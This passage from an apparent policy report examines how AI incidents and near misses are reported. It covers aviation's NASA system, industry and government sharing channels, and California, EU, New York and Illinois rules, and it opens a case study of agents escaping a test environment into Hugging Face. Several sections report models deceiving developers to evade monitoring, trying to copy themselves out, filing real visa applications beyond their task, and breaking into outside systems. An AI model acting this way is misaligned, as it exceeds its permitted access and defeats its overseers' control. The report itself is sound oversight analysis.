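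Confidentiality could help most with near misses, because there is no victim to complain and the company may be the only one that knows. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. At 300 to one, a system that received only 5% of near misses would collect about 15 reports for each harmful event.

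Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to accidents for AI. A near miss is informative only if the same cause could do damage another time. An AI agent that tries to delete a customer's database and fails only because it lacks permission is a good example, because the next customer may have granted that permission.

### How the aviation system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

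The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975 and within a year turned to NASA to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, so people have less to fear from telling it about a mistake. The FAA helps fund the system and grants immunity to people who report.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

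1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic or other aviation worker files it online or by post. They can report a hazard as well as a specific event, including one they only observed.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. They look for urgent hazards and group together reports of the same event.
3. They select some reports for full analysis, and may phone the person who filed one to clarify the details.
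4. They remove identifying information. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the person's name and the date, as proof that they filed the report.
5. After a final check, the anonymised record of a fully analysed report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA is not allowed to tell the FAA who was involved, even if the FAA asks, and the FAA is not allowed to ask. NASA also removes company names, according to slides from NASA (2016).

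The immunity is narrower than the confidentiality. Suppose a pilot taxis onto the wrong runway by mistake, files a report, and the FAA learns of the error from the control tower. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
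- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

The returned strip lets the pilot prove the last point. These limits make it hard to use a report as cover for deliberate or repeated misconduct.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an anonymised alert to whoever can fix it. Urgent alerts go out as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. NASA discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call, but it cannot order a correction. In 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X after a notice about confusing taxiway markings there. Another notice that year led the FAA to correct a discrepancy between two charts about which way waiting aircraft should circle.

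The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, roughly 70% of them from pilots, and issued 36 alerts.

These totals are poor evidence of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. NASA acknowledges that no one can count the accidents the system prevented. The changes that followed from reports are better evidence of the system's value. NASA credits it with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

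### Seven design choices and nine industries

In a paper at the AI conference AAAI, Wei and Heim examined when an AI reporting system should copy aviation. They reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They used earlier research to derive seven dimensions on which such systems differ. The last column shows where the aviation system falls on each dimension.

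| Dimension | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Mainly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
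| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, research and a public database |

A flaw in an AI model is a hazard. Releasing the model creates a situation in which the flaw could hurt someone, and a near miss is an event in which it almost does.

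A reporting system's goal limits most of its other design choices. A regulator that collects reports to punish companies will discourage them from volunteering any, so few systems achieve both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the systems meant for learning. They may also be more eager to receive incident reports than regulators, who can worry that a large number will make them look ineffective.

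Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, and it can supply most of the reports a government receives. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submitted 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a US government database of problems with medical products. Mandates can also change behaviour. After states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. But the effect of a mandate depends heavily on its wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

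Wei and Heim conclude that an industry may not learn enough from mandatory reporting alone, because severe events are rare and knowledge of smaller ones is scattered among users, employees and companies. Voluntary systems can fill that gap, which is a case for having both. However, Wei and Heim did not compare the costs and benefits of incident reporting with those of other policies.

They are less sure that AI should copy the aviation system. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, and NASA runs that version too, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Having the same neutral recipient and promise of confidentiality was therefore not enough. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have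 almost no unions. An AI failure can also involve a developer, a cloud provider, an app company and a hospital, whereas an aviation incident stays within one industry.

Another difference is that pilots need a licence from the FAA, so the FAA has something valuable to offer in return for a report. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by the developer. Equivalent protection for engineers would have to come from the developer or from whistleblower law.

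### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the industry, runs the main confidential exchange between AI developers. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data.
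- **Threats**, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

Only the participating companies see the shared material. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets, some too sensitive to publish. It planned a trial with other leading, non-member developers.

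The update doesn't say how many reports were shared, who shared them, or which flaws members fixed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether a given member shared a hundred jailbreaks or none. The full agreement is not public either. A participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, complains that this makes it impossible to tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

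The exchange also isn't designed to record incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes it from incident reporting, in which companies typically tell an authority about an event within a set time. If a developer found that its staff had switched off a monitoring system, it might share any general lesson with other members, but the published categories don't clearly cover the mistake itself.

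### Government exchanges and the planned centre

Developers can also report security problems to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a US federal agency that works with companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. In a playbook, CISA (2025) explains how partners can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what protections apply and what the agency will do with the information. The agency and the partners it shares a report with can see the details, while the public may see only an advisory about the flaw.

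This exchange is better suited to a stolen model or a hacked server than to a model that deceived its testers without any outside attack. On 12 November 2026, a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such reports would come from the victims, so they could reveal misuse that a developer had missed or kept quiet about.

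The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Industries such as finance and energy already have these centres, which collect warnings from members and pass them on. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job jointly to the White House's national cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

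In February 2026 an official at CISA, the Homeland Security agency, said that discussions about the centre were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). No launch has followed, and nobody has announced who would see the centre's data or what it would publish. CISA was also missing from the White House's AI task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). Its absence could make it harder to coordinate the centre with other AI policy. A body calling itself AI-ISAC announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025), but it does not appear to be the government's centre.

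The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that strengthening existing trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Cybersecurity offers some support for this view. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements in that field. These requirements are spread over 22 agencies and sometimes duplicate one another, which makes the data difficult to combine.

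*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) instead favours a dedicated centre with its own staff and rules. It finds that existing channels cannot consistently collect AI incidents, remove the sensitive details and pass on the lessons to competing developers. As a result, a failure that one organisation discovers often remains unknown to others until it happens again, as it did before the crash of TWA 514. The argument is stronger for near misses, which have hardly any channels, than for cyberattacks, which already have several.

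### Antitrust, contracts and safe harbours

*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked information and incident sharing second among all priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, but it does not list information sharing among them.

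Gekker and colleagues identify antitrust law, liability and contracts as three legal obstacles. Antitrust law forbids competitors to coordinate in ways that restrict competition. A developer that warns its rivals about a jailbreak probably has little to fear. But six developers might discuss a near miss and agree to delay their next models until they understand it. A customer or an antitrust authority could challenge this as an agreement between competitors to hold back products, even though the delay might make everyone safer.

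The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. Even so, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government.

Contracts can prevent developers from sharing incidents even when the law allows it. A hospital's agreement with a developer might forbid the developer from sharing the hospital's data, including the conversation in which a model gave dangerous advice. The developer could ask for permission, but the hospital may want to keep the incident quiet.

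A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. Gekker and colleagues suggest developing one for companies that share safety and security information in good faith. The exchange would need written limits on what members could discuss, to keep safety work separate from decisions about products and prices. It would also need rules on who could see each kind of information, and a rule that members use it only to reduce risks. The exchange's computers would need strong security, since a collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

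They leave the legal details to others. One possible principle from aviation is to protect the report without excusing what it describes. If an AI agent destroyed a customer's records, the customer could still sue and use its own logs as evidence, but not the developer's confidential report. If a safe harbour also blocked the lawsuit, developers would have a reason to report, but the people they had harmed could not sue for compensation.

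The closest existing model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies liability protection when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap keeps the protections in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Three dozen business groups have pressed Congress to renew the law, and *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that leading associations want it extended for another ten years. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

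Protection has also weakened elsewhere. In July 2026 CISA announced ANCHOR-CI, a new framework for sharing information about critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that ANCHOR-CI's charter omits the liability protections of the council it replaced. Companies had relied on those protections to discuss incidents candidly in groups. AI developers considering a new exchange will probably notice that such protections can easily be lost.

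### More reports, less public checking

Confidentiality brings in reports that would otherwise not exist, but it removes the details that outsiders need to check a company's claims. For example, nobody could use NASA's aviation database to test an airline's claim that its pilots never used the wrong runway, because NASA has removed the airlines' names. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

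Confidential near-miss reporting keeps less information from the public in aviation than it would in AI. Airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory powers, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Near-miss reports can stay confidential because other evidence about serious accidents is available. AI has no public investigator with a similar role.

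The two industries' systems also differ in whom they protect. A pilot can tell NASA about a hazard without asking the airline, whereas the Forum's members decide as companies what to share. The Forum's confidentiality protects the same organisations whose claims outsiders want to check. A system that took near-miss reports directly from engineers would be closer to the aviation model and might reveal failures that managers preferred to hide. Engineers whose contracts forbid such disclosures would need legal protection.

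Anonymised summaries are the easiest compromise. They work well in aviation because thousands of pilots could have written any given report. With only six developers in an exchange, a description of an unusual failure might identify the company. Publishing totals would be safer. Suppose an annual summary listed 40 near misses, 15 of them involving agents that evaded monitoring. Outsiders would learn that this was a common problem and could ask every developer about it. They would not know whether a particular developer had all 15 cases or none, or whether the 40 were most of that year's near misses or a small fraction.

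**Delayed release** would eventually give outsiders the details. Gekker and colleagues observe that AI vulnerabilities can become irrelevant within months as models change, so publishing a full report after a year might often do little to help attackers. But Wei and Heim warn that safety failures can be harder to fix in the model than ordinary security flaws. A promise to publish "once fixed" could therefore postpone publication indefinitely, so a set date with narrow exceptions would be better. Developers would still fear embarrassment or lawsuits, so they would probably report less than to a system that never named them. The developer might also have replaced the model with a more capable one by the time the report came out.

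**An independent recipient** could see the names and details without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues proposed such a neutral third party in 2020. Its independence would depend partly on who paid for it. The Forum is funded by the companies whose information it handles, whereas NASA's reporting system is funded by the government, not the airlines.

The recipient would also have to decide what to keep. NASA destroys the original reports, which keeps courts and hackers from obtaining them later but also prevents auditors from checking them. An AI body that kept the originals could compare them with a developer's logs and publish a narrow finding, such as whether the developer had reported every near miss in a random sample. Developers might share less if they expected this, so the body would need to agree in advance on what it would check and publish. It would also need access to the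 logs, because the reports alone could not show what a developer had left out.

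## Legal duties to report AI incidents to governments

Under voluntary exchanges, each developer decides what to share. California and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to government, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Most of these duties apply only after serious harm, so a developer can lawfully leave many warning signs unreported.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

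SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
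4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Under the first definition, a developer does not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model unless someone gets hurt. The injury might happen months later in another country, and the developer might never connect it with the theft. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the condition of death or bodily injury to this definition and to the one for loss of control.

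The second definition probably covers only disasters, because SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage. The state would learn of an event that large without a report, though it might not know that an AI model had contributed.

Only the fourth definition covers a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. It sensibly exempts tests designed to provoke deception, since testers would otherwise have to report the behaviour they set out to elicit. The exemption is narrow, so an incident could still qualify if a model deceived its developer during a test of its coding ability. An agent that openly ignored a restriction would not qualify, because the definition requires deception. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and outsiders would rarely know that the incident had happened.

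### Deadlines and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police rather than Cal OES.

The 24-hour rule provides limited early warning because it applies only to events that already meet one of the four definitions. If thieves stole a model's weights and threatened to use them against a hospital, but nobody had been hurt yet, SB 53 would set no deadline for telling anyone.

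SB 53's reporting form has to cover only four things: the event's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. The law therefore doesn't guarantee that the state will learn what caused an incident or whether the developer fixed it.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. An outside researcher could report an incident that a developer had missed or hidden, if the researcher knew enough to explain why it qualified.

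Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. The state could learn from them about models that the public has never seen, although the developer carries out the assessments and writes the summaries.

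### Secrecy and penalties

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. If a report listed two incidents, outsiders could not tell which developers were responsible. A total of zero would be easier to use, because if an incident from the same period later became public, outsiders could ask whether it had fallen below the reporting threshold or the developer had failed to report it.

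The office has disclosed little so far. Its web page for the reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describes what developers and the public can submit in confidence but does not list the number of reports received. The state has commented on one case, saying that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

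A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones, so a smaller company that hid an incident would apparently not be fined under it.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most capable models. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to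 property or the environment.

The Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines, which Kodama and Chen set beside California's:

| What happened | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it meets one of the four definitions |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it results in death or injury |
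| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it meets one of the four definitions |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it meets one of the four definitions |
| Deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk but harms nobody | No deadline | 15 days |

The European rules cover far more kinds of harm than California's, and they cover the theft of model weights even before anyone is hurt. California's rules cover one kind of warning sign for which the Code sets no reporting deadline.

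European reports must also contain much more. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The developer includes what it knows at the time and records what is missing. It then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's behaviour and any safeguards that failed. It must keep the documents for at least five years.

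The report must also describe any related patterns found while monitoring the model, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of earlier near misses after a serious incident, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own.

The European Commission has published a template for these reports. It states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, which resembles the EU's approach to data breaches. The law firm Act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice. The firm also expected the template to have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

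A company that declined to sign the voluntary Code, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents under Article 55 and show that it complies by other means. The Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $5 billion in annual turnover, the limit would be $150 million, or 150 times California's maximum for a single violation.

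Article 73 sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. The company that provides the system must report serious incidents to the national authority of the country where they happened. It normally has 15 days to report, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would let the main high-risk rules start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Article 73 has little practical effect until a system legally counts as high-risk, so when it takes effect in practice depends on those dates.

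### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Kodama and Chen describe the two laws as otherwise quite similar, although New York requires more detailed safety frameworks. After three days a developer may know little about the cause of an incident, so a short deadline works best if the state also asks for updates. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

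In Illinois, the emergency management agency will handle incidents. The law's most important addition may be the independent audits that begin in 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that the auditor will review whether developers comply with their own policies. An auditor reading a company's records for that purpose might also find an incident that the company should have reported.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the three states. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This is a good reason to prefer reporting duties to fixed technical standards, but the definition of a reportable incident can become outdated too.

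Other states are considering similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### The gap in US federal law

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the general laws that cover some incidents.

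**Securities law** requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure must describe the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances. An incident could alarm the public but cost the company too little to qualify. The rule doesn't apply to privately held developers, although Anthropic has filed for a public share offering.

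All 50 states have data breach laws, which require companies to tell people when certain kinds of their personal information have been exposed. Some also require companies to report the breach to a regulator. These laws could apply if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems and exposed patients' records, but they might not if it touched only the hospital's software.

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. This gives developers a reason to be truthful but does not require them to report incidents, and the commission can act only after it learns of a problem.

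A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. For example, if a model tried to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall stopped it, there would be no data breach, no harmed consumer and probably no effect on investors.

The executive branch began to address this gap in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of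 designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The day after Michael's appointment, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers events in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so weakens its operator's limits on its task or people's ability to oversee it. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. The practices also define a "control near-miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they set up channels for reporting both.

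These definitions cover most of what the general laws miss, but the practices are voluntary. California could give similar federal guidance legal force. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if it is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would then break California law if it didn't meet the document's requirements.

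Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for AI developers. Merken and Scarcella mention a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. They also describe a Senate proposal for a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Department could ask companies for evidence of their precautions. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would essentially turn the approach of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, both still before Congress in December, also provide for incident reports.

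Most other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Warning signs below the threshold

The table applies three sets of rules to four events. The answers are readings of the published definitions, since no court has interpreted them.

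| Event | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | US federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | 5 days | Cybersecurity incident |
| A model under test files real visa applications | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| A model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, raising the risk of a catastrophe, and staff stop it | 15 days | Probably not reportable | Control incident or near miss |
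| A person dies after following a chatbot's advice | Probably not reportable | 10 days | Not a control incident |

A reporting threshold based on harm is easy to apply, because it is usually clear whether someone has died. But it delays the first report until someone is harmed, and AI incidents can reveal a dangerous flaw long before then. The model that filed the visa applications did little damage because the form happened to be harmless, but the same behaviour could do much more damage on a live system that controlled payments or medical equipment.

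GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also recommends that governments require independent investigations of the most serious cases, specify which data developers must preserve, and check that developers fix the failures. Better ways to trace an agent to its developer would also help, because the victim of a break-in may not know whose model was responsible.

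The brief points out that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and voluntary disclosures by AI companies. This is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because mandatory reports are mostly confidential and the public would probably not have learned of the incidents even if every developer had filed them. The state's own statement that the Hugging Face break-in fell below its threshold is better evidence.

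A threshold can also exclude models capable of harm. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting on open models and AI agents as well. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer with a duty to report it.

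### The case against lower thresholds

More reports are useful only if someone can work through them, so a government office needs a good way to sort reports before it asks for many more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lower threshold brought a state office 2,000 near-miss reports a year, of which 40 revealed a serious flaw, and its staff could investigate 200. If they chose at random, they would find about four of the 40. If a well-designed form let them rank the reports so that half of the serious ones were among the 200, they would find 20.

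Reporting also takes developers time, and vague definitions add to the burden because companies have to pay lawyers to decide what counts as a reportable incident. R Street, a think tank that opposes much AI regulation, puts New York's RAISE Act on a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI law. It warns that such laws bring "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements. This objection is weaker for the largest developers, which already investigate their own failures, but it would be stronger if states extended the same duties to small companies or open-source projects.

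A more serious problem is that reporting duties can discourage developers from looking for incidents. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has fewer incidents to report. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would probably have made no difference.

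SB 53 only partly addresses the problem that a developer can benefit from not looking for incidents. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, and must follow those descriptions, but they decide how hard to look. The EU's duty to keep track of relevant information is stronger. The federal practices are more detailed and call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. A rule requiring such logs would make it harder for a developer to benefit from not looking, because an auditor could search them later.

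A lower reporting threshold would also expose developers to more of the legal risk that already discourages voluntary reports. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but it gives developers no immunity for what they reveal. A report might show that the company had broken its own safety framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for that. GovAI's brief suggests testing safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

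These objections are mostly about how governments collect near-miss reports, and different rules for different events could address many of them. A state could keep short deadlines for reporting actual harm and let developers report near misses in batches. California already receives periodic summaries of internal risk from large developers. Adding a count of near misses by type and a short description of the worst ones to these summaries would take little work and would not overwhelm the office that receives them.

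### Putting SB 53 into practice and expanding it

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published advice on implementing SB 53 on 10 November 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait for evidence. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence first, partly through incident reports.

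They say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early design choices that will affect how it manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The two aims depend on each other because fuller reports take longer to assess. The advice could carry unusual weight because Michael Chen, one of the writers, has since joined Cal OES. Two other contributors have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

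State politicians were already planning to go further. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). At an Assembly hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, legislators questioned company executives and experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

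The agencies' recommendations followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- They would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
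- The state could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

The summary gives no new threshold or deadline for incident reports. It justifies the proposals by citing dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so a revised definition would presumably cover such escapes even if nobody was injured.

Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign it. Two laws he has already signed could help sooner. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. If the state gave those auditors access to developers' logs, they could check for unreported incidents.

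## The Hugging Face incident as a test of both mechanisms

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Few AI incidents have produced as much public evidence. Most of it can be traced to its source, so disclosures prompted by law can be separated from voluntary ones.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. California later sued the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped.

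| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people outside OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity | Nothing from OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | Hugging Face knew about the attack, but not whose models were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a security notice | An AI agent had broken into the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it | Which developer was responsible, and a short account of the events |
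| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | How many agents took part, and in what order things happened |

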